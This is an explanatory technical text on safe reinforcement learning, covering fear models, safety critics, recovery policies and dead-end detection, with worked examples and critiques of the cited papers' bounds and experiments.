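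This second network, the fear model, is a classifier $F(s)$ that estimates the probability that a failure will follow within $k_r$ steps, where $k_r$ is the fear radius. A state within that many steps of a failure is a danger state. The designer must choose the radius and supply a detector, such as a collision sensor, that recognises a failure once it has happened. The agent learns from experience which states are dangerous.

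### One episode of intrinsic fear

Suppose an agent with a fear radius of 20 is playing Cart-Pole and drops the pole at step 200. The detector registers a failure, and the agent copies the last 20 states into a danger buffer and the 180 before them into a safe buffer. If the pole had fallen at step 15, all 15 states would have gone into the danger buffer. During a run without a failure, a state counts as safe once the agent has survived another 20 steps. The agent also stores every transition in its ordinary replay buffer, as DQN does.

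After each step, the agent updates both networks once. Half of the fear model's batch is danger states, labeled 1, and half is safe states, labeled 0. A batch of 32 therefore contains 16 danger states, however long ago the last failure happened. With uniform replay in the earlier example, only one batch in 3,100 contained a crash. The pseudocode has no rule for deleting states from either buffer.

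The Q-network trains on an ordinary batch, but with a penalty in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ is the penalty subtracted from the reward when the predicted probability of danger is 1. If $s'$ ends the episode, the target is $r - \lambda$. Lipton and colleagues omit the discount factor $\gamma$ from the formula. This is probably a mistake, because without discounting the values would grow without limit in a game such as Adventure Seeker, which a good player can continue indefinitely.

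The penalty can reverse a choice well before the edge. For example, a player in Adventure Seeker might be at 0.94 on the hill, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a fear factor of 40 and a value of 90 for the best action in either neighbouring state. Without fear, the target is 90.05 for a step right and 90.03 for a step left, so the player goes right. If the fear model outputs 0.6 at 0.95 and 0.1 at 0.93, the targets become about 66 and 86, and the player goes left.

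With intrinsic fear, the Q-network can still forget, so the agent may drift back towards the edge. But the first transitions it stores there already include the penalty, so it can correct its estimates without falling. This works only if the fear model still predicts the danger, which the balanced batches are meant to ensure.

Balanced batches also change what the classifier's output means. Suppose that one state in a thousand across the agent's history is a danger state, and that a particular kind of state leads to failure 1% of the time. That is ten times the average danger. A classifier that trains on equal numbers of each class learns to output

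$$\frac{0.01/0.001}{0.01/0.001 + 0.99/0.999} \approx 0.91$$

for this state. The output is a measure of how much more common such states are before failures than elsewhere, and it can be far higher than the actual probability. As with oversampled crashes in Q-learning, the result is extra caution, but here the designer can limit it through $\lambda$.

### How much reward the fear can cost

An agent that maximises reward minus fear is solving a different problem from the original one. The 2016 version of the paper argues that the best policy stays the same if the fear model outputs zero in all safe states and the best policy never enters a danger state. Theorem 1 in the 2018 revision drops the second condition and limits the damage instead. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted if $\gamma < 1$, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1.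 If an optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, and $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for the problem with fear, then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon.$$

The proof first compares the two policies in the problem with fear. There, $\pi^*$ would lose at most $\lambda$ on a fraction $\epsilon$ of its steps, so it would still earn at least $\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$. The policy $\tilde\pi$ is the best one for that problem, so it earns at least as much. Removing the penalties cannot lower what $\tilde\pi$ earns, so the same bound holds in the original problem.

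The bound's usefulness depends on the product $\lambda\epsilon$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative once $\lambda\epsilon$ exceeds 1. With the fear factor of 40 that Lipton and colleagues use in Adventure Seeker, $\lambda\epsilon$ exceeds 1 if the optimal policy spends more than 2.5% of its time in danger states.

Adventure Seeker almost certainly fails this condition. Its fear radius is 5 steps of about 0.01 each, so the danger zone begins near 0.95. Moving the turning point 0.01 closer to the edge adds 0.01 to the reward per step but makes a fall more likely, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a fall forfeits about 95 in discounted reward. A rough calculation puts the best turning point at about 0.945, where noise would carry the player above 0.95 on roughly a third of its steps. Even with the climb from the start included,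 the optimal policy spends over a fifth of its discounted time in the danger zone. The theorem then allows a loss of about 9 per step, although the maximum reward per step is 1.

The argument behind the theorem can still give a useful guarantee here, because it works for any comparison policy, not just an optimal one. A player who turns back at 0.9 earns about 0.9 per step and is above 0.95 on only about one step in 7,000. If the fear model is zero below 0.95, this player's fear penalty averages at most 0.006 per step, so the best fearful policy must earn at least about 0.89, which is about 0.05 less than the optimum. That loss is small, given that at 0.9 the noise would push the player off the edge less than once in 100 million steps.

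A real fear model also makes mistakes, and Theorem 2 deals with those. It compares an agent whose fear model has learned from $N$ labelled states with an agent whose fear model is perfect. If both use the same discount factor, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned model costs the agent no more than the order of

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

in average reward. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The cost shrinks as the agent collects more labelled states, but a fear factor of 40 requires 40 times as many of them as a factor of 1 for the same guarantee. The full theorem also allows the agent to plan with a smaller discount factor, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the fear model but adds a cost for short-sightedness.

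This guarantee assumes that the fear model is trained on the same kinds of states it is later applied to. That assumption fails while the agent is learning, because each new fear model changes the policy and therefore the states the agent visits. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for the difference between the states that successive policies visit. More data does not shrink this term, which disappears only if the policy converges.

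### What happened to the failure counts

In Adventure Seeker, the fear factor reached its full value of 40 within the first 1,000 moves. All five agents with intrinsic fear permanently stopped falling within 14 attempts at the hill, whereas the plain DQN never stopped.

Cart-Pole was harder. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred failures, compared with the plain DQN's 4,000 to 5,000, but others did badly. Lipton and colleagues found that in the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. In the good runs, the output often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell a mildly dangerous position from a hopeless one.

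They therefore lengthened the radius to 20, accepting that some states would appear in both buffers and get intermediate scores. At the start of training, however, every episode lasted fewer than 20 steps, so all states counted as dangerous and training diverged. They solved this by raising the fear factor gradually over the first million steps. With these settings, the agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN.

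Too much fear can do harm in Cart-Pole. Suppose the fear factor is 10 and the fear model outputs 0.33 even for an upright pole. Each step then gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3.3, for a net reward of −2.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about −230 over an endless episode. Dropping the pole at once gives only −10, so an agent that maximised this altered reward would learn to fail as quickly as possible.

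The evidence for fewer failures is weaker on the Atari games. Lipton and colleagues report improvements on Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. In Seaquest, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, they used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Averaged over three runs, the agents with intrinsic fear had about the same catastrophe rate as the plain DQN and a much higher reward. These agents seem to have lost fewer lives early on and later accepted more losses in exchange for points.

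The small fear factor may explain why the method improved reward on Seaquest but not safety. A penalty of at most half a point per step gives the agent frequent information about which positions are bad, which can help it learn the game faster. But the penalty is small enough for a skilled agent to ignore when there are points to win near an enemy. Seaquest probably also breaks the method's main assumption, since a good player has reasons to go near things that can kill it.

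The method clearly reduced failures only in two small problems where danger builds up over several steps. Lipton and colleagues warn that it might not work where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because then there is no danger zone to learn. Their comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement comes from the balanced buffers and how much from the penalty, although oversampling failures without a penalty had not helped.

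### A safety critic for a walking robot

A walking robot that scuffs a foot may fall half a second later, so falls have the gradual build-up that intrinsic fear relies on. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, used a related method to train a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They keep failures in a separate buffer for the same reason as Lipton and colleagues, so that the network that predicts falls does not forget earlier kinds of falls as the policy improves. The policy learns with PPO, which keeps no old data, so only the safety predictor's buffers hold failures from earlier in training.

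The predictor is a safety critic, a network that gives each state and action a safety score. It learns from horizon labels, which are 1 if the robot does not fall within the next $H$ steps and 0 if it does. Intrinsic fear sorts states in nearly the same way, but gives every state inside the radius equal weight. Ju and colleagues weight each unsafe example by $0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps until the fall, because a distant fall could have had many other causes. A state 25 steps before a fall counts for about 28% as much as the moment of the fall.

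Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 20% of every batch from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. They also require the critic to satisfy a consistency condition from control theory. Along a safe stretch of walking, the critic's score may fall in a single step by at most half of its distance above a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.9, for example, may fall to 0.7 but no lower. This discourages scores that stay high until the last moment and then drop sharply.

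To avoid false confidence in unfamiliar states, the robot uses five critics trained from different random starting weights and averages only the lowest two predictions (the most pessimistic 40%). If the critics estimate the chance of staying upright at 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the robot uses 0.55 instead of the ordinary average of 0.77.

In intrinsic fear the prediction changes only what the agent learns. Here it also changes the action before the robot carries it out. Let $u_0$ be the action that the policy proposes, as a list of motor commands. The filter computes $g$, the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the safety score fastest, and turns the consistency condition into a requirement of the form $g^\top u \ge c$. If $u_0$ meets the requirement, the robot executes it. If not, the filter applies the correction

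$$u = u_0 + \frac{c - g^\top u_0}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,g,$$

where $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the five critics and $\lambda_s$ is a constant. With a single motor, $g = 2$, $c = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.2$, the proposal falls short by 0.6. If the critics agree completely, the filter adds 0.3 and the robot executes 0.5, which just meets the requirement.

The term with $\sigma$ makes the correction smaller when the critics disagree, which seems backwards for a safety device, since disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar situations. But Ju and colleagues set $\lambda_s$ to 1,000, so the effect is small unless $g$ is close to zero, in which case the critic gives little indication of which way to correct. They also train the policy to propose actions close to the filtered ones, so the filter has less to correct over time.

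Ju and colleagues tested the trained robots on flat and on uneven ground, with random errors in the motor commands and sudden pushes that made conditions harsher than in training. Ordinary PPO, which had trained with randomised physics, failed in most episodes once motor errors became moderately frequent. PPO with a neural barrier function, a learned safety filter that looks one step ahead, did better. The new method had the highest overall success rate in each of the four settings, and its advantage was largest when motor errors were frequent. They do not report how often the robot fell during training.

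The choice of horizon mattered, much as the fear radius did in Cart-Pole. They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, at 50 steps per second. One step gave too little warning. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be overcautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. They recommend 25 steps, or half a second, but list a horizon of 5 in their settings, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.

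The new critic also warned of falls earlier than the predictor from SafeFall, a system that detects when a humanoid robot is about to fall. On flat ground, the critic raised the alarm an average of 30 steps before a fall, compared with 12 for SafeFall's predictor. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. The critic's horizon is only 25 steps, so a warning 30 steps ahead is earlier than its labels justify. This would fit with its pessimistic average and its training on mostly unsafe examples.

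The accuracy figures for the two predictors are hard to interpret. On flat ground, the new critic missed 8% of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 7% of safe ones, compared with 17% and 2% for SafeFall's. One would expect fewer misses and more false alarms from a more cautious predictor, but these error rates would imply an accuracy above 90% for the new critic, and Ju and colleagues report 62%.

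None of the experiments isolates the effect of using two buffers. They vary the horizon length, compare a critic that takes only states as input with one that also takes actions, and substitute SafeFall's labelling method. Testing the claim about forgetting would require training the same critic from a single mixed buffer and checking whether it forgot early failures. The good results support the combination of horizon labels, pessimism and filtering, but the value of the separate failure buffer remains a reasonable assumption.

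### Collisions at an intersection

Separate buffers can also correct for an excess of failures. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, 2025) simulates cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Early in training, the cars act almost at random and collide constantly. A risk predictor trained on this experience without rebalancing it could learn to rate nearly every situation as dangerous, making the cars too cautious to cross.

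Dong and Guo therefore store sequences that end in a collision in one buffer and sequences that end at the destination in another, and draw half of every batch from each. Each buffer holds up to 10,000 sequences. Their predictor is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It takes the last ten states and actions, gives the recent ones extra weight, and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. The risk is one term in the reward of a SAC agent that controls each car's acceleration. The printed formula adds the risk to the reward, which would encourage dangerous driving, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

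The simulated drivers brake for each other and can get stuck in the middle of the intersection, so during training Dong and Guo also count a car as having collided if its speed there drops below 0.1 metres per second. The collision buffer therefore includes deadlocks as well as crashes, and the predictor learns to predict both.

After training, they switched off this extra rule and ran 1,500 test rounds.

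| Method | Collision rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0% | 199.26 s |
| Earlier learning method with a rule for resolving conflicts | 0.19% | 61.57 s |
| Dong and Guo's method | 0.10% | 50.81 s |

The new method had about half as many collisions as the earlier learning method. A simple queueing rule had none, but it made cars wait four times as long. The comparison is also weak evidence about the risk predictor, because the two learning methods differ in many other ways. For example, the earlier one only tells cars to stop or go.

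A second experiment removed parts of the method. The collision rate was 0.061% with the full method, 0.068% without the risk predictor, and 0.076% with a predictor that gave recent steps no extra weight. Compared with having no predictor, the full method had 7 fewer collisions per 100,000 vehicles and the plainer predictor had 8 more. It would take roughly a million vehicles per condition to distinguish the difference between 0.061% and 0.068% from chance. Dong and Guo averaged tests of 1,000 simulation steps over three sets of random seeds, which cannot have involved nearly so many vehicles.

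One test showed that the extra weight on recent steps makes the predictor respond to the car's latest action. In a risky situation, changing only that action from hard acceleration to hard braking lowered the predicted risk from 0.99 to 0.29, while the plainer predictor's output barely moved, from 0.042 to 0.039. An agent can learn which action to avoid from a prediction that changes with the action in this way. But the test covered only one situation, picked to show this effect, and as with the walking robot, no experiment compared the separate buffers with a single one.

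### Danger labels from clumsier policies

All these predictors learn from what happened under the agent's policy at the time. They label a state dangerous if that policy failed soon after it, whether or not a better policy would have failed too. For example, an untrained Cart-Pole agent may drop the pole within 20 steps of starting from an almost perfectly upright position. Intrinsic fear then puts that position in the danger buffer, even though a skilled agent could balance the pole from there indefinitely.

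Balanced sampling limits how much later experience can correct the mistake, even though the skilled agent adds the same position to the safe buffer thousands of times. Suppose near-upright positions make up 10% of the danger buffer, all from early training, and 20% of the safe buffer. In batches that draw equally from both, the classifier receives one danger label for every two safe labels at such positions, so it learns to output about 0.33. If the safe buffer grows from 100,000 states to 10 million with the same mix, the output remains 0.33, because only the proportions within each buffer matter. With unbalanced sampling, the output would fall towards zero as safe experience accumulated.

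The fixed share of failures in each batch therefore preserves outdated warnings along with valid ones. New failures would gradually change the mix in the danger buffer, but an agent that has stopped failing adds none. The penalty can also keep the agent away from a state, so it never gathers the safe experience that would lower the state's danger score. A driving agent that once spun off the road in the rain might avoid rain permanently, even after it has learned to steer.

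Lipton and colleagues start from a definition that avoids this problem. Under it, a state is dangerous if some sequence of fewer than $k_r$ transitions leads from it to a failure, regardless of the policy. But an agent cannot check every sequence, so it uses its own failures as a substitute. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the learned danger zone therefore depends on the policy, and consider setting its size based on the worst possible policy. In practice, they got better results with a wider radius than this analysis would suggest, which includes even more states from which a competent agent could recover.

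Several features of these methods reduce the problem. Raising the fear factor slowly, as in Cart-Pole, keeps the earliest labels from shaping the policy when they are least reliable, although they stay in the buffer. Ju and colleagues give distant failures less weight, which also helps because a state long before a fall is the most likely to have been recoverable. However, the weight is still 0.77 at a distance of five steps. SafeFall labels the first two thirds of a run as safe, the last tenth of a second as unsafe, and everything in between as ambiguous. This makes the labels near a fall more trustworthy, but the predictor gives less warning.

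A designer can also let old failures expire. Dong and Guo's buffers have a fixed size, and if new collisions replace the oldest ones, the labels come to reflect more recent driving. But an agent that no longer crashes would keep its old labels, because it has no new collisions to replace them. Deleting labels by age would remove them, but the predictor could then forget the danger altogether, which is the problem the separate buffer was meant to solve. In a simulator, a more precise option is to restart the current policy from stored danger states and remove the label from those it now survives.

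Another remedy is to have someone who knows the task provide the labels, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong to train the classifier that imitated a human overseer. These labels record the overseer's judgement of each action, so they do not become outdated as the agent improves. However, the overseer must be able to recognise danger in time, and the classifier learns to repeat the overseer's mistakes.

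The remaining option is to estimate the danger under the agent's current policy, even when older policies produced the stored experience. A safety critic can do this by bootstrapping, which means computing the risk of a stored transition from its own risk estimate for the action the current policy would take next.

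## Estimating the probability of failure from stored experience

Ju and colleagues trained their safety critic on labels that recorded how soon a fall followed each state, whereas most safety critics learn the probability of failure by bootstrapping. The failures stay in a replay buffer, and training encodes information from them in the network's weights. The network gives an estimate for any state and action, including ones not in the buffer, but it cannot retrieve a particular failure.

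### How risk spreads backwards

Two methods from 2020 share the same recursion. They are SQRL, from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and the method that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, named in their title:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

The cost $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the action that the current policy takes in the next state. A failure ends the episode, so the factor $1-c$ stops the recursion there. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the estimate is the probability that the agent ever fails. A lower $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives less weight to distant failures.

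Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and hits it after four steps, and let $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ be 0.7, the default in SQRL. The crash state has a risk of 1. One step before the crash, the risk of driving on is 0.7, and going back through the three earlier steps it is 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24. Now suppose the policy learns to turn away two steps before the wall, nine times out of ten. Driving on from that point still has a risk of 0.49, but the policy rarely does so. Three steps before the wall, the estimate therefore drops from 0.34 to $0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.49 \approx 0.034$, although the stored crash has not changed.

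A fear model with a radius of 3 would label the last three states before the crash as equally dangerous, and would keep those labels after the robot had learned to turn. The recursion can also combine experience from different episodes. Suppose the robot once crashed after a junction and later reached the same junction by a new route. The recursion then assigns some of the crash risk to the new route too, as long as the policy still sometimes takes the turn that led to the crash.

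Risk can spread back as far as the stored transitions connect, but the discount limits how early it can trigger a response. An agent that rejects actions with a risk above a threshold $\epsilon$ reacts to a crash that is certain to happen $n$ steps later only if $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^n > \epsilon$. With a discount of 0.7 and SQRL's default threshold of 0.1, the agent reacts at most six steps ahead, since $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$ and $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$. The designer still has to choose a warning distance, as with the fear radius, but does so indirectly through the discount and threshold.

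### Pretraining a critic and masking actions

SQRL trains an agent in two phases. The agent first practises an easier version of the task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and learns a policy and a safety critic. It then moves to the target task, where the critic restricts its actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues had to decide whose risk the critic should estimate. A critic that learned from the agent's whole history would be too pessimistic, because reckless actions often followed careful ones early in training. They therefore collect its training data with a masked policy, which never takes an action that the critic rates as too risky:

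$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To apply the mask, the agent samples several candidate actions, discards those with risk above the threshold and chooses among the rest, giving preference to actions that are more probable under the original policy. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the least risky one. During pretraining, it seeks actions just below the threshold so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. In the target task, a penalty on risk also trains the policy to propose actions below the threshold.

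Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses in the target task then has a discounted failure probability below $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pretraining has covered every state and action the agent will meet, and that a safe action always exists. The last assumption fails when, for example, a robot has already tipped too far to recover.

Even if the theorem held, it would limit a discounted probability, which can be far lower than the chance of failing during an episode. Consider a robot that falls with a probability of 4% at every step. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.7$, its discounted risk is

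$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.04}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.96} \approx 0.085,$$

which is below the threshold of 0.1, but the robot would last only 25 steps on average. The theorem excludes this case with a further assumption, that any action which can lead straight into a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$. Walking robots face many smaller risks than that.

The implementation also departs from the theory in how it computes the critic's target. Srinivasan and colleagues sample the next action from the policy without the mask because, early in training, the critic overestimates risk and the mask would reject most safe actions. The critic therefore estimates the risk of a policy that takes more risks than the one the agent follows.

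SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer path around them. In the second, a four-legged Minitaur robot learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then has to speed up to 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand learns to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then has to turn it further without dropping it. The comparisons included SAC without a critic and four earlier methods for safe learning, all with the same two phases.

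During learning on the target task, the spider trained with SQRL fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes. The Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with plain SAC. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than any other method, but it was too cautious, and plain SAC achieved a higher reward with more drops. These figures leave out failures during pretraining, which lasted 50,000 steps for the spider, 500,000 for the Minitaur and a million for the cube. They therefore show that an agent can carry a memory of failure to a related task, but are weaker evidence of how many failures it needs to form that memory.

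The designer can also control how much risk the agent takes by changing the mask's threshold. The spider walked around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and took the direct route between the pits at 0.2.

Whether the critic can forget failures depends on when it trains. Srinivasan and colleagues train it on a small buffer of recent episodes, because recent data gives more accurate estimates of the current risk. Once the agent becomes safe, new episodes soon replace the failures in this buffer. Their pseudocode for the target task does not update the critic, which would prevent forgetting but also stop the critic from learning from new falls. Elsewhere, however, they describe the critic as adapting alongside the policy.

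### Handing control to a recovery policy

Recovery RL uses the critic to decide which of two policies should act. A task policy pursues reward, and a recovery policy tries to lower the estimated risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The agent executes that action if its estimated risk is at most $\epsilon$. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

This raises a problem for the task policy's memory. Suppose the task policy proposes moving right into a wall, and the recovery policy moves left instead. If the agent stores the executed action, the task policy learns what happens after moving left but nothing about its own proposal, which it may repeat forever. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. In the task policy's buffer, moving right then appears to take the agent left, away from the goal, so the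 task policy learns that the proposal is useless.

The safety critic must be trained on the executed action instead. If its buffer contained the proposed action, it would learn that moving into the wall is harmless, since no crash followed. The agent therefore stores each step twice, with the proposed action in the task buffer and the executed action in the safety buffer. In the experiments, the agent rarely completed the task without relabelling. The task policy also learns to act under the recovery policy's protection and may never learn that the wall is dangerous, so removing that protection after training could be unsafe.

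The critic and recovery policy train before the agent starts the task, on a set of offline transitions that includes constraint violations. A violation means entering a state marked unsafe, such as by hitting a wall or toppling a block, and ends the episode. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In the manipulation tasks, they guided a gripper towards a block and added noise to its movements when it came close.

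| Task | Offline transitions | Violations among them | Later violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | Almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | Almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Object extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
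| Obstacle avoidance on a physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The ranges in the last column cover two versions of the recovery policy, one that learns actions directly and one that plans with a learned model of the environment. In object extraction, where a gripper has to lift one block without toppling the others, the critic flagged the danger before nearly every violation, but the recovery policy could not prevent it. On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that a late warning counts in these figures as an error of the recovery policy, so the high percentages do not prove that the critic was good.

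The offline violations also protect against dilution for a while. In object extraction, the critic trains on batches of 1,000 transitions, which initially contain about 18 violations. If 80,000 safe steps then filled the buffer to its 100,000 limit, a batch would still contain about 4. This protection comes largely from the large batch size and would end if the buffer began to delete its oldest data.

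Most of the agent's knowledge of danger seems to come from these staged failures. Performance on object extraction dropped sharply without pretraining, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning from the agent's own experience. A set of 1,000 offline transitions also worked well. It contained about 18 violations, if violations were as common in it as in the full set.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measure the trade-off between success and safety as

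$$\frac{\text{cumulative successes} + 1}{\text{cumulative violations} + 1}.$$

In the reported experiments, Recovery RL achieves a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot, a da Vinci surgical system. The ratio is calculated after adding one to each count, so an agent with 199 successes scores 200 if it has no violations and 10 if it has 19. A 20-fold difference can therefore reflect 19 violations, and an agent's first violation halves its score. The ratio excludes violations in the offline data.

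The simulated comparison covered six tasks, with ten runs of each method. The baselines were plain SAC, a fixed penalty for violations, and four methods that use a safety critic to train a single policy, including SQRL. Every method with a critic pretrained it on the same offline data, so the comparison fairly tests how best to use that data. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task, and any method with fewer violations on a task also had fewer successes. Thananjeyan and colleagues show the violation counts only as curves. On the physical robot, they ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL with only two others, plain SAC and a method that adds a weighted risk penalty to the policy's objective.

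### Overestimating risk on purpose

A safety critic is most dangerous when its estimate is too low, because the agent then takes the action. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a critic that errs towards caution. It minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

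where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer and $y$ is the usual target from the recursion. The last term makes the estimates accurate. The bracket after $\alpha$ lowers the estimates for actions in the buffer and raises them for actions that the current policy would take.

If $Q_C$ were a table, the minimum would be

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the stored transitions from state $s$. Suppose a car has braked in 80% of its stored visits to a state and accelerated in 20%, but its current policy does each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting in the experiments, the estimated risk of accelerating rises by 0.75 and that of braking falls by about 0.19. Averaged over the current policy, the critic overestimates the risk by about 0.28. The extra caution applies to actions that the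 policy has recently come to favour, and it disappears once the buffer contains them as often as the policy takes them.

The agent samples up to 100 actions and takes one whose estimated risk is below a threshold, or the least risky one if none is. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the failure probability that the designer allows per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and the agent has just failed in 1% of episodes, the threshold is only 0.0002.

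Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_C - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The constant $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. The bound is tighter when the critic overestimates more, because the policy must then satisfy a stricter constraint than the designer set.

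With the experiments' settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the part of the bound that depends on $\epsilon_C$ is about $1400\,\epsilon_C$. Unless overestimation offsets this term, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out once $\epsilon_C$ is above 0.0007. Offsetting the term requires an average overestimate of about $14\,\epsilon_C$. If an update changes the risk in some state by 0.1, the critic would have to overestimate by 1.4, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that too much overestimation would leave the agent with no acceptable action, which is why they stop after 100 samples. They also concede that the guarantee fails early in training.

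They tested the method in five simulated tasks:

- a point agent and a car each navigate around traps;
- a robot arm pushes a block without toppling it, and in another task without leaving a marked area;
- a four-legged Laikago robot walks without falling.

The baselines were TRPO, an ordinary method, with and without a penalty of 10 for failing; CPO, a constrained version; and a safety critic that estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 networks. The conservative critic cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, while earning similar or higher reward. The paper reports failure counts only as curves averaged over four runs. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but much later than the conservative critic.

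Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set $\chi$ to zero. With this setting, $\epsilon$ is never positive, so the agent usually falls back on the least risky of its 100 candidates, which an untrained critic cannot identify. The environment signals only that a failure has happened, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything. After about 500 episodes of 500 steps each, the failure rates dropped below the thresholds. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures but slower learning of the task.

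### States from which there is no escape

A warning helps only while some action can still prevent the failure. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied dead ends, states from which every course of action leads to an undesired end. In their setting, the environment signals the undesired end but not the dead end, which may lie many steps earlier. For example, a robot that has tipped past its balance point is in a dead end, but the only signal comes when it hits the ground.

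Dead ends also slow exploration. If they are common and the reward is far away, an agent that acts at random almost never reaches it. The 2019 paper calls this the bridge effect. To address it, the paper proposes learning a separate value function for dead ends and using it to limit how often the agent may try each action. The researchers tested a random explorer with this restriction on tasks that included Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which many mistakes are fatal and rewards are rare.

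Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, extended the idea to fixed records from which an agent learns without acting. Their value function $Q_D$ gives a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting:

$$Q_D(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a')\big].$$

The maximum means that $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that anyone could achieve after action $a$. A state is a dead end exactly when $Q_D$ is −1 for all actions. The method then limits the probability of each action to

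$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a),$$

so an action that leads to a dead end 80% of the time may receive a probability of at most 20%.

In the example with the wall, a robot that always drives straight has an estimated risk of 0.34 three steps before the crash under the usual recursion, but if it can still turn away safely at the next step, $Q_D$ is 0. The estimate would thus ignore crashes that only a poor early policy would have had, which caused the difficulty with stored danger labels. However, the maximum also selects actions that look safe only because the data contain few examples of them. Fatemi and colleagues note that this overoptimism leads to more missed dead ends and fewer false alarms. They add a second network that estimates the best chance of a good outcome, and treat a state as a dead end only if that chance is also low.

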